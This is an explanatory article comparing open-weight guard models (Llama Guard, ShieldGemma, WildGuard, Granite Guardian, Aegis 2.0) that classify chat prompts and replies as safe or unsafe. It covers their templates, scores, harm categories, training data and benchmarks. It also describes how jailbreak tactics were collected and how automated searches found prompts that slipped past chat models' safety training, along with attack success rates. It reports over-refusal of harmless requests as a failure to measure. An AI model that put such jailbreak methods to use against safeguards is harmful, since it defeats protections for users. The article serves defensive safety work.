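# Open guard models after Llama Guard: ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and NVIDIA Aegis

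## What the four guard models judge and how they answer

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and it runs alongside the chat model a person is talking to. It can be used for prompt classification, which checks the user's message so that the application can stop a harmful request before the chat model replies. It can also be used for response classification, which checks the reply together with the message that led to it so that the application can withhold a harmful reply. Neither task changes the chat model.

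Four families of guard model with open weights (parameters that anyone may download) followed Meta's Llama Guard of December 2023: Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's Aegis. Before Llama Guard, developers who wanted to filter conversations with an AI assistant could reuse tools built for moderating websites, such as Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) wrote that these tools did not distinguish users' requests from assistants' replies, enforced a fixed policy, could not be retrained by outsiders and used small models.

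Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter model. Its plain-text input contains a harm taxonomy (a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions), an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and if the answer is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. The other five categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.

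The list of categories is part of the input, so a developer can edit it without retraining the model. To train the model to follow such edits, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some training inputs and relabelled those examples "safe". A verdict from such a model is therefore always relative to a policy, the written rule in its input.

### Measuring a guard model

A guard model can flag a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or pass a harmful one, which is a miss. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmful, and a guard model flags 25 prompts, 15 of them harmful. Precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

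F1 does not count the 70 harmless prompts that the model correctly passed, so it depends on the mix of items in a test. If the test had 800 harmless prompts instead of 80 and the model still flagged one in eight of them, F1 would drop to 0.22, although the model would be no worse.

F1 also requires yes-or-no decisions, but many guard models produce a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold. Two other measures don't require one. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly picked harmful item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall and focuses on the harmful class. A model with a good AUC can still have a poor F1 if its threshold is badly chosen.

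### ShieldGemma: a probability for one policy

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The input contains, in order, a line giving the model the role of a policy expert, the user's message, the chatbot's reply if there is one to judge, a single safety principle, and the question of whether the text violates it. The principle is worded differently for users and chatbots. For example, in Google's *Model Page*, a prompt must not contain hate speech or seek to have it generated, while the chatbot must not generate it. The model's answer begins with "Yes" (a violation) or "No".

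Software that uses ShieldGemma usually ignores the word itself and reads off how probable each of the two words was. Zeng and colleagues turn these into one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

Here LL is the log likelihood of a word, T is a temperature and α is a constant that expresses extra uncertainty. In their tests, Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 and α to 0. With these settings, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the score is the probability of Yes divided by the sum of the probabilities of Yes and No. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.70 and No a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. The remaining 0.10, spread over all other words, does not affect the score. Raising either T or α pulls the score towards 0.5. The same probabilities give 0.65 with T = 2 and α = 0, and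 0.73 with T = 1 and α = 0.1.

In the software documented on Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* page, a prompt passes if its score is below a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. The prompt with a score of 0.78 fails at that setting but would pass if the developer raised the threshold to 0.8. A homework helper for children and a tool for crime novelists could reasonably use the same model with different thresholds.

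Checking a prompt against four policies takes four runs. Zeng and colleagues use the highest score as the overall verdict, so adding a policy can raise the result but never lower it. If each of four checks wrongly flagged 2 harmless prompts in 100, and the errors were independent, the combined check would wrongly flag nearly 8 in 100. Real errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) name the repeated runs as a weakness of ShieldGemma because they make it awkward to apply many policies on the fly. However, separate runs give each harm its own score, which allows a different threshold for each.

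Google also warns on its page that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how the user words the principle. ShieldGemma 2 applies the same pairing of a policy with a Yes/No score to images, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*.

### WildGuard: harm and refusal as separate questions

WildGuard takes the user's prompt and the chat model's reply as input, but no policy. In one run, it classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. It outputs labels without scores.

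In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the question about refusal with the example of a programmer who wants to stop a running program and asks, "How to kill a Python process?" One possible reply gives the command, and another declines to provide instructions for acts of violence. The prompt and both replies are harmless, so a classifier that judges only harm gives the two exchanges identical labels. Only the refusal label separates the useful answer from the mistaken one, so it is needed to measure whether a chat model refuses harmless requests too often.

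Before WildGuard, evaluators could try to infer refusals from harm judgments by counting an unsafe reply as compliance and a safe one as a refusal. Rao and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 2, Meta's successor to Llama Guard. It worked tolerably on harmful prompts, with an F1 of 85.0 out of 100, because a safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. On a set that also included harmless prompts, F1 fell to 64.1. WildGuard, which was trained on refusals directly, scored 93.4 and 92.8 on the two sets, respectively.

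Refusal can also be hard to define. A chat model given several tasks, one of them harmful, may complete all but that one. Rao and colleagues count this "selective refusal" as a refusal, and they count a reply that first objects and then helps as compliance. They acknowledge that others may draw these lines differently. Still, their human annotators agreed more about refusal than about harm. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies.

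### Granite Guardian: a definition in the template, and checks on retrieved documents

IBM's template resembles Google's. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Granite Guardian*. It contains a role for the model, the text, a definition of one risk between special markers, and a request for "Yes" (the risk is present) or "No". The score differs from ShieldGemma's in one detail, the treatment of word variants. Language models often have several tokens for the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it. Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all such variants among the 20 most likely tokens, then divide the Yes total by the sum of the Yes and No totals.

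Granite Guardian's default definition is a broad category called harm, for content "considered universally harmful". Narrower definitions cover particular risks, and developers can write their own. In an example from IBM's current documentation, a custom rule prohibits personal information in a user's message, and the model answers "yes" when the user types a social security number. IBM says custom definitions require testing.

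Granite Guardian also checks for failures that have little to do with harm, in chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. Many business chatbots use this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, and it can fail in three ways. The documents may be irrelevant to the question (context relevance), the reply may include claims that the documents do not support (groundedness), or the reply may fail to address the question (answer relevance). Padhi and colleagues illustrate groundedness with a passage about *Eat*, a film by Andy Warhol. According to the passage, Jonas Mekas first showed the film on 16 July 1964, and Mekas was born on 24 December 1922. If a reply gives Mekas's birth date as the date of the first showing, the correct verdict is "Yes", meaning that the risk is present.

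A reply is grounded in a document if the document supports it, even if the document is wrong. A correct fact from outside the document does not count as grounded.

IBM has since added more criteria. One covers faulty calls to software tools, such as a call that passes a video's ID as `video_id` when the tool expects `aweme_id`. Another, evasiveness, covers replies that avoid engaging without sufficient reason. WildGuard's refusal label is similar, but it also counts justified refusals. IBM's newer models can write out their reasoning before the verdict.

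### Aegis: named categories and "Needs Caution"

Like Llama Guard, NVIDIA's models name the categories of violation they find. The Aegis 2.0 models of 2025 return a short record in JSON format with up to three fields: the safety of the user's message, the safety of the reply, and a list of violated categories. In an example from NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), a user asks in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence and the assistant declines. The record marks the user's message "unsafe" and the response "safe", and gives the category as guns and illegal weapons. The category list covers the whole exchange, so when both the message and the reply are unsafe, the record does not show which one violated which category. It also has no field for whether the assistant refused.

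The taxonomy includes an unusual label, "Needs Caution", for items with too little context to tell whether they are safe. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Aegis* so that annotators would not have to call every ambiguous item unsafe. Developers then decide how to treat these items. For the first generation, NVIDIA trained two versions of Llama Guard, a Defensive model that treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a Permissive model that treats it as safe.

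This choice had little effect on how the two models ranked items from less to more harmful, but it changed the cutoff between safe and unsafe. On a public test set from OpenAI, the models ranked items almost equally well, with an AU-PRC of 0.844 for Defensive and 0.847 for Permissive, but their F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.77. On NVIDIA's own test set, both had an AU-PRC of 0.941, and the order of the F1 scores reversed, with 0.85 for Defensive and 0.76 for Permissive.

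Rao and colleagues tested each model as a guard for Tulu 2, an open chat model, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts (prompts worded to hide their purpose or slip past safety training). Without a guard model, 79.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded. The Defensive model cut this to 12.4% but led to refusals of 16.0% of the harmless prompts. With the Permissive model, 32.7% of the harmful prompts succeeded and 3.6% of the harmless ones were refused.

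For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues mapped "Needs Caution" to safe and left a defensive version to future work. A developer could easily miss this, because the template in NVIDIA's 2025 overview still lists "Needs Caution" among the unsafe content categories.

### Four lists of harms

| Family | Categories | How they appear in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Six trained: sexually explicit information, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, obscenity and profanity. Google reports results for the first four only. | One Yes/No score for each policy supplied |
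| WildGuard | 13 subcategories. *Privacy*: sensitive information of organisations, private information of individuals, copyright violations. *Misinformation*: false or misleading information, material harm by misinformation. *Harmful language*: stereotypes and discrimination, violence and physical harm, toxic language and hate speech, sexual content. *Malicious uses*: cyberattacks, fraud and illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, mental health and over-reliance crises. | They do not appear |
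| Granite Guardian (2024) | General harm; social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence, jailbreaking; context relevance, groundedness, answer relevance | One Yes/No score for each definition supplied |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core: hate, sexual, suicide and self-harm, violence, guns and illegal weapons, threat, personal information and privacy, sexual (minor), criminal planning and confessions, harassment, controlled substances, profanity. 9 fine-grained: illegal activity, immoral or unethical, unauthorised advice, politics, misinformation and conspiracy, fraud and deception, copyright and plagiarism, high-risk government decisions, malware, manipulation. | A list of the violated categories |

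WildGuard's 13 subcategories differ from the other entries because they guided the writing of its training prompts, but the finished model never outputs them. Rao and colleagues identify this as a gap for future work.

NVIDIA's category count depends on which labels are included. The 12 core and 9 fine-grained categories make 21, and "Other", a label for unsafe content that fits nowhere else, makes 22. Adding "Needs Caution" and "Safe" brings the total to 24. The 2025 overview counts 23, leaving out "Safe". The template that NVIDIA published for a later model, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, has a different set of 22, which includes "Needs Caution" but not "Other".

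The models also categorize the same content differently. ShieldGemma puts instructions for suicide under dangerous content, while Aegis 2.0 has a separate category for them. Only Aegis 2.0 has a separate label for sexual content about minors. Only WildGuard and Aegis list misinformation and copyright. The models differ most on jailbreaks. IBM treats an attempt to manipulate the chat model as a risk in itself, and its documentation flags a prompt that merely tells the assistant to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments. Rao and colleagues treat adversarial wording as a style that harmless requests can share, and their training data include thousands of elaborately worded prompts labeled "harmless".

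With a short fixed list of harms, such as Google's four published policies, a developer knows fairly well what the makers tested, and each run is simple. But harms outside the list may go unnoticed, and the model then scores low on tests that include them. A long list covers more harms and lets an application tell users why it blocked them, which Ghosh and colleagues consider important in commercial products.

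It is less clear that a long list of categories improves the basic verdict of safe or unsafe. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a model with all the Aegis 2.0 category names in its input instead of only the core ones, average F1 over four tests rose from 0.787 to 0.803. After they added examples of refusals to the training data, the model with the shorter list scored slightly higher, at 0.813 against 0.808. Categories in long lists also overlap. Even in Google's tests, which covered only four harms, GPT-4 marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too.

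A user who writes their own policy isn't limited to a fixed list of categories, but has to show that the model applies the policy correctly. Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B accepts rules such as a ban on investment advice, though NVIDIA warns that its performance may fall on very specific policies. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier tested an Aegis 2.0 model on definitions that were not in its training data. F1 was 0.895 for medical advice, 0.875 for legal advice and 0.722 for financial advice, although all three definitions list what a model should not do and what it can do in the same way. Extra training on dialogues with rules about permitted topics raised all three scores, but financial advice reached only 0.748. The author of the financial policy could not have predicted this gap from its wording, so a developer who writes a policy also needs labelled examples to test it.

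## How the training data were made

A guard model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. People or language models can write the text, and either can label it. The four teams split this work differently. "Synthetic data" usually means text that a language model wrote, even if people labelled it.

| Family | Source of the prompts | Source of the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
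| ShieldGemma | Mostly a language model | Three people per example | 10,500 for training, 4,500 for testing |
| WildGuard | Mostly language models | Mostly GPT-4 | 86,759 for training |
| Granite Guardian | People and language models | Three people per example for the human-labelled part | About 10,000 human-labelled pairs, plus synthetic data |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mostly existing collections | People for whole conversations, three language models for replies | 34,248, of which 1,984 are for testing |

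### ShieldGemma: synthetic text with human labels

Google started with 134,000 examples, most written by its own language model, Gemini. As *ShieldGemma* describes, Gemini first lists topics that could lead to hate speech, dangerous content, sexual content or harassment, and kinds of text that people ask chatbots for, such as emails and tweets. A language model then combines items from these lists into requests. For example, it combined chefs, stereotypes, a report, hate speech and the UK into a restaurant worker's request for a report on how hot-headed head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group under Google's policy, so the harm type used to generate a request could not serve as its label.

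ShieldGemma's data began with 50,000 generated prompts and 50,000 prompts with replies. For another 20,000 examples, one model criticised batches of these and a second used the criticism to write new ones, half to add variety and half to add difficulty. The last 14,000 came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations between people and AI assistants that Anthropic released.

Many of these examples were near-duplicates or easy to classify, so Google used a method called cluster-margin to choose 15,000 for human labelling. BERT, a small language model, turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to group the texts. Gemma 1, an earlier Google model, estimates the probability p that each example breaks a policy, and the margin is |p − 0.5|. Examples with probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.08 have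 margins of 0.47, 0.05 and 0.42, so the second is the most uncertain and is picked first.

The last step takes uncertain examples from each cluster in turn. If one cluster has 50 of them and another has 3, a sample of 10 includes all 3 from the small cluster and 7 from the large one. Google also kept 10% of the examples with large margins, in case Gemma 1 was confident and wrong. The test examples went through the same selection, so Google's own test also over-represents examples that Gemma 1 was uncertain about.

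Three raters judged each example, and the majority decided its label. Google then made extra training examples by swapping identity terms, for instance one ethnicity for another. People removed the bad rewrites, and each remaining example kept the label of its original. Keeping the label the same whichever group a sentence names should make the model less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of harm.

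The prompts targeted four of ShieldGemma's six harms, leaving out obscenity and violence. Only 40 test examples contained obscenity and 70 contained violence.

### WildGuard: matched prompts with machine labels

Rao and colleagues built WildGuard's training set so that a model could not identify harmful prompts by alarming words or elaborate wording alone. They listed narrow topics by hand under each of their 13 subcategories of harm and used GPT-4 to write harmful requests about them. They also had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one asking for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. They then used WildTeaming, which collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations, to rewrite both kinds of prompt in an adversarial style.

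Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several chat models with an added instruction to comply or refuse, which gave them both a compliant reply and a refusal for each prompt. They also trained an early classifier and looked at its mistakes. Many involved replies that give a warning and then help, so they used GPT-4 to write more examples of this kind.

The finished set has 48,783 prompts without replies and 37,976 with replies. About 87% of it is synthetic. Only 1,888 prompts come from real users' conversations with chatbots, and 9,491 come from older collections written by annotators.

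Almost all the labels in WildGuard's training set also come from machines. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic exchanges, and Rao and colleagues re-sorted replies that did not match the intended type. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the real users' prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the annotator-written ones. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a later safety classifier trained on this set, wrongly describes the labels as "human-annotated". People labelled WildGuard's test set, but they checked only a sample of 500 items from the training set.

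In that check, GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority vote on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, 95% for whether the reply was a refusal, and 82% for whether the reply was harmful. If the 82% rate held for all 37,976 replies, the majority vote would differ from GPT-4's harm label on about 6,800 of them.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) later relabelled prompts from WildGuard's data and found much less agreement, with human labels matching the original ones on only 72.5% of prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 15.2% and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for direct ones (7.0%), which suggests that GPT-4 missed some disguised requests. However, these annotators chose among four answers, two of them for uncertain cases, and the comparison merged the four into safe and harmful. Some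 of the difference from the 92% may therefore come from how the question was asked rather than from GPT-4's errors.

### Granite Guardian: human labels in three phases

Padhi and colleagues hired annotators through the company DataForce. Three people independently judged whether each prompt and reply was safe, and which kinds of harm it contained. In the first phase, the annotators labelled 7,000 pairs. The prompts were opening messages from HH-RLHF, and three language models generated the replies.

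The second phase concentrated on difficult examples. A version of Granite Guardian trained on the first batch gave each new pair one score for safe and one for unsafe. Padhi and colleagues sorted the pairs by the larger score, lowest first. A pair with scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would be near the top, and a pair with 0.98 and 0.02 near the bottom. Google's margin would give the same order, but IBM's procedure has no clustering step to avoid choosing many similar examples.

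Of 11,000 candidates, the model classified only 409 replies as unsafe. Annotators received 1,000 pairs, of which the model had classified 400 as unsafe and 600 as safe. Since those 400 were nearly all of the 409 available, there was hardly any selection by uncertainty among the unsafe pairs.

In the third phase, people labelled about 2,000 synthetic pairs. IBM made its synthetic prompts much as Rao and colleagues had, but used open Mixtral models instead of GPT-4. It also adapted their instruction for writing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. To cover jailbreaks, IBM had language models rewrite harmful requests in disguised forms, and used automated tools to search for prompts that got past the safety training of Mixtral and Granite models. Padhi and colleagues wanted these data to capture the intent behind an attack as well as its result, so a prompt could count as a jailbreak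 risk even if it produced nothing harmful.

The data for checking retrieved documents needed a different method. IBM started with public datasets that pair a passage with a question and a correct answer, and had a language model write faulty versions. One passage is about Peggy Seeger, an American folk singer who lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was the wife of James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of Miller's wife:

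- "British" is an ungrounded answer, because the passage contradicts it.
- A reply that she has lived in Britain for more than 30 years is true to the passage but does not answer the question.
- A question about her father's name does not fit the passage, so it serves as an example of poor context relevance.

The instruction given to the language model determines each example's label, so no one has to judge the examples individually. The label is wrong whenever the model fails to follow the instruction, for example by writing a correct answer when told to write a wrong one.

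IBM still describes its training data as DataForce's labels on HH-RLHF samples plus synthetic data, which now also covers longer conversations and faulty calls to software tools.

### Aegis 2.0: one label for the whole conversation

The full 2025 paper on Aegis 2.0 reports 34,248 samples, made up of 16,880 prompts without replies and 17,368 with replies. An earlier abstract by Ghosh and colleagues gives a total of 30,947.

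Ghosh and colleagues took potentially harmful prompts from four sources. One is AART, the automated method that Google used to generate prompts for ShieldGemma, so their claim that the prompts come from real-world interactions, unlike the synthetic ones in other datasets, is only partly true. The replies come from Mistral-7B, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. This left the data short of refusals, so Ghosh and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 write 5,200 replies that decline or redirect harmful requests, and labelled them all safe.

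Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labeled the other 29,048 samples, and each sample received at least three annotations. The majority label was "unsafe" for 15,012 samples, "safe" for 10,196 and "Needs Caution" for 3,840. Treating "Needs Caution" as safe therefore determined the label of 13% of the human-annotated samples.

To keep the work manageable, the annotators labeled each conversation as a whole instead of labeling the prompt and the reply separately. If a user asks how to ship a bomb and the assistant declines, the conversation is labeled unsafe because of the request. Copying that label to the reply would train a guard model to treat correct refusals as harmful.

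Ghosh and colleagues labeled replies in unsafe conversations by majority vote of a "jury" of three language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma 2). If the annotators had found the whole conversation safe, the reply was labeled safe too.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the jury's effect in an ablation, retraining the model with parts of its data or design removed. They removed these parts one after another without restoring any, so the synthetic refusals and fine-grained categories were already gone when they replaced the jury's labels with conversation labels. F1 for replies then fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's test and from 0.789 to 0.521 on a second test. Prompt scores changed by less than 0.03.

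A rough calculation suggests that the model had learned to judge the request instead of the reply. WildGuard's test contains 810 harmful prompts and 299 harmful replies, so a model that ignored the reply and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have a precision of at most 299/810 = 0.37. Even with perfect recall, its F1 would be only 0.54, which is close to the measured 0.511.

Ghosh and colleagues marked every prompt in an unsafe conversation as unsafe, reasoning that it was either harmful itself or drew out a harmful reply. The jury did not correct the labels on prompts. Their rule makes sense for a jailbreak, but it would mislabel a harmless question that gets a harmful answer, such as the one about buying a tiger in Llama Guard's example.

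The three-model jury was also not fully independent, because Ghosh and colleagues chose its models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's on 2,000 samples. WildGuard had learned mainly from GPT-4's labels, so those labels indirectly influenced Aegis 2.0 as well. A model that Ghosh and colleagues trained on WildGuard's own labels for replies averaged 0.824 over four tests, slightly higher than any version that used the jury.

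NVIDIA has since expanded this set with more synthetic data, reaching 386,661 samples in nine languages through automated cultural adaptation and translation, according to *CultureGuard* (2025). This process can carry mistakes in the English data into the other languages. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B on explanations written by another language model, according to its *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* page.

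### Which data made a difference

Granite Guardian's developers attribute much of its ability to the quality of its training data (IBM Research, *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*). Rao and colleagues tested the importance of data more directly by retraining WildGuard, leaving out one of its four data sources each time. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Training data | Adversarial prompts, WildGuard's test | Prompts, public tests | Replies, public tests | Refusals, WildGuard's test |
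|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 85.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| Without synthetic adversarial data | 77.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 |
| Without synthetic direct data | 85.7 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Without real users' prompts | 84.6 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 88.6 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 84.5 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 88.4 |

The largest drop was on adversarial prompts, where the score fell from 85.5 to 77.1 without the synthetic adversarial data. Those data make up nearly half the training set, so part of the drop could be due to having less data. But removing the synthetic direct data, more than a third of the set, barely changed the score on adversarial prompts, so the kind of data seems to matter more here than the amount.

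Real users' prompts make up only about 2% of the training set, but removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat, a test made from real conversations, by 10.3 points. The synthetic prompts evidently did not cover everything that real users write. Removing the annotator-written prompts lowered scores on public tests of replies by 6 points, even though those prompts have no replies attached.

Removing a data source sometimes raised a score. Overall F1 for prompts on WildGuard's test rose from 88.9 to 89.8 without the synthetic direct data, and F1 for replies on the same test rose from 75.4 to 76.5 without real users' prompts. Differences of about a point are too small to support a conclusion about any one source.

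The choice of base model mattered less. Rao and colleagues trained six models of similar size on the full data, and their F1 for prompts on WildGuard's test set ranged only from 88.2 to 89.5.

### Synthetic data or human labels

The best argument for synthetic text is that some harms are rare in collected conversations. IBM found only 409 unsafe replies among 11,000 candidates, and Ghosh and colleagues were still looking for more examples of threats and of sexual content about minors. A language model can write examples on any topic the developers name, along with harmless versions for contrast.

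Machine labels also save money. Rao and colleagues paid annotators $4,305 in total, mostly to label roughly 2,700 items in their tests and audit. At that rate, human labels for the whole WildGuard training set would have cost about $140,000.

The argument for human labels is that they are independent of the model that wrote the text. If GPT-4 fails to recognise some kind of harm, it may leave that harm out of the prompts it writes and mislabel it where it does occur. A guard model trained on these data would have the same gap, and a test labelled by GPT-4 would not reveal it.

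Human annotators also disagreed with one another. WildGuard's annotators agreed least on whether a reply was harmful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance), more on whether a prompt was harmful, and most on whether a reply was a refusal (0.72). In the training audit, GPT-4's match with human votes followed the same order, at 82% for harmful replies, 92% for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals.

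Aegis's annotators agreed about 74% of the time, which may be no better than a kappa of 0.50. If two people choose between two equally common labels, they agree half the time by chance, so 74% agreement gives a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.48. Padhi and colleagues report agreement from 0.67 to 0.89 across categories, with the lowest figure for jailbreaking in replies. They do not name the statistic, so these numbers may not be comparable with the others.

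Language models disagree with each other too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several models' labels on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that each pair conflicted on 10–20% of the items. It also cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models do on such tasks. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues left a fourth model, Nemotron-4-340B, out of their jury partly because its labels were so similar to those of two other candidates.

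Later projects also combine machine and human labels. For *ProGuard* (2025), researchers kept a label if at least two of three models agreed, and people then checked 300 samples. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter rule for relabelling nine datasets, including WildGuard's. Researchers kept a label only if three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which settled 20,133 samples, and human annotators labelled the disputed ones. This directs human effort to the difficult cases, but no person sees an example that all three models get wrong in the same way. Sending some confidently classified examples to human raters, as Google does, is one way to catch such errors.

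## How accurate the models are in their makers' tests and in later ones

All four makers published tests in which their own model finished at or near the top. Those results date from 2024 and January 2025, so they don't show how the models rank today. They also depend heavily on how each team configured the competing models. For example, ShieldGemma 9B has an F1 of 0.694 on ToxicChat in Google's test, but 0.181 on part of the same dataset in IBM's.

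### The makers' claims

According to *ShieldGemma*, its 9-billion-parameter model beat the first Llama Guard by 10.8 points in AU-PRC and WildGuard by 4.3 points in F1 (a point is 0.01). Both figures are averages over two public test sets, OpenAI Moderation (1,680 texts from the web) and ToxicChat (about 10,000 user messages).

ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard comes entirely from the OpenAI set, where ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 0.821 and WildGuard 0.721. On ToxicChat, WildGuard was slightly ahead, with 0.708 against 0.694. Google also chose the threshold that gave ShieldGemma its best F1 on each test. WildGuard has no threshold to adjust because it only outputs yes or no, and a developer without labelled traffic could not choose ShieldGemma's threshold this way. On the OpenAI set, Google also gave ShieldGemma the dataset's own definitions of harm, which WildGuard cannot accept.

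*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both models on the same two sets. ShieldGemma scored 0.792 and 0.670, and WildGuard scored 0.720 and 0.707, so ShieldGemma's average lead falls from 4.3 points to 1.8. Google's choice of thresholds may explain part of the difference.

WildGuard's developers compared their model with GPT-4. On five public tests of prompts, WildGuard's average F1 was 0.861 and GPT-4's was 0.846. On four public tests of replies, the averages were 0.824 and 0.820. On WildGuard's own test, GPT-4 did better on replies (0.773 against 0.754) and on refusals (0.924 against 0.886). WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on GPT-4's labels, thus roughly matched GPT-4 on this one task.

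IBM pooled several public datasets of prompts and replies and tested Granite Guardian 3.0 against Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but not against WildGuard or Aegis. The table gives some of the results from Padhi and colleagues.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
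| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.852 | 0.627 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.857 | 0.607 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.849 | 0.295 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.262 |

ShieldGemma's recall is so low partly because Padhi and colleagues gave it only one policy, dangerous content, for every test, while Granite Guardian used its broad definition of harm and Llama Guard used its full default list. A model that checks only for dangerous content should let through an insult or a sexual message, which the test counts as a miss. This probably explains much of the fall to 0.181 on ToxicChat, although IBM also used a different part of the dataset and counted jailbreak attempts as harmful. The AUC there was still 0.851, so ShieldGemma ranked the messages fairly well but scored most of the harmful ones below the threshold.

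Granite Guardian's lead also varies with the data. On prompts from NVIDIA's first Aegis test, the 8B model had an F1 of 0.874, compared with 0.743 for the best Llama Guard. Those prompts come from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the prompts for most of IBM's human-labelled training data. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 was ahead, with 0.792 to Granite Guardian's 0.745.

Padhi and colleagues report that Granite Guardian's check for whether a reply is grounded in retrieved documents had an average AUC of 0.854 over nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. It came second to MiniCheck (0.873), a 7-billion-parameter specialist that splits a reply into single facts and checks each one against the document, and was barely ahead of WeCheck (0.850), which has only 0.4 billion parameters. The nine datasets don't test Granite Guardian's checks for context relevance and answer relevance.

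### The advantage of testing on one's own data

Three of the makers built test sets from the same material as their training data. The table below shows F1 scores for prompts on each test set. ShieldGemma's scores on the other two makers' tests come from *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), and the comparison between WildGuard and the Aegis 2.0 model comes from Ghosh and colleagues.

| Test set | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 model |
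|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma's | **0.828** | 0.779 | not tested |
| WildGuard's | 0.542 | **0.889** | 0.821 |
| Aegis 2.0's | 0.725 | 0.819 | **0.868** |

Each maker's model scores best on that maker's own tests. One reason is that the training and test examples come from the same pipeline. WildGuard's test prompts are a held-out part of its synthetic data, and Google and NVIDIA likewise each split one collection into training and test sets. Training therefore exposes a model to the same topics, phrasing and language-model writing patterns that appear in the test. Google says it expected a gap between ShieldGemma and GPT-4 when comparing them on individual harms, because only ShieldGemma had been trained on similar data.

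The makers also define harm differently. WildGuard's test includes misinformation, privacy and copyright, which are not among ShieldGemma's harms. NVIDIA labels a harmless question as harmful if it drew a harmful answer, so a guard model that passes the question gets a miss on the Aegis 2.0 test. In such cases the score measures agreement with a maker's rules more than skill at recognising harm.

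A model's training data can also overlap with another maker's test. WildGuard's training set includes some of the data used to build NVIDIA's first Aegis training set. On the first Aegis test, WildGuard scored 0.894, above NVIDIA's own Defensive (0.848) and Permissive (0.829) models. This is the only clear case of a maker's models scoring below a competitor's on the maker's own test.

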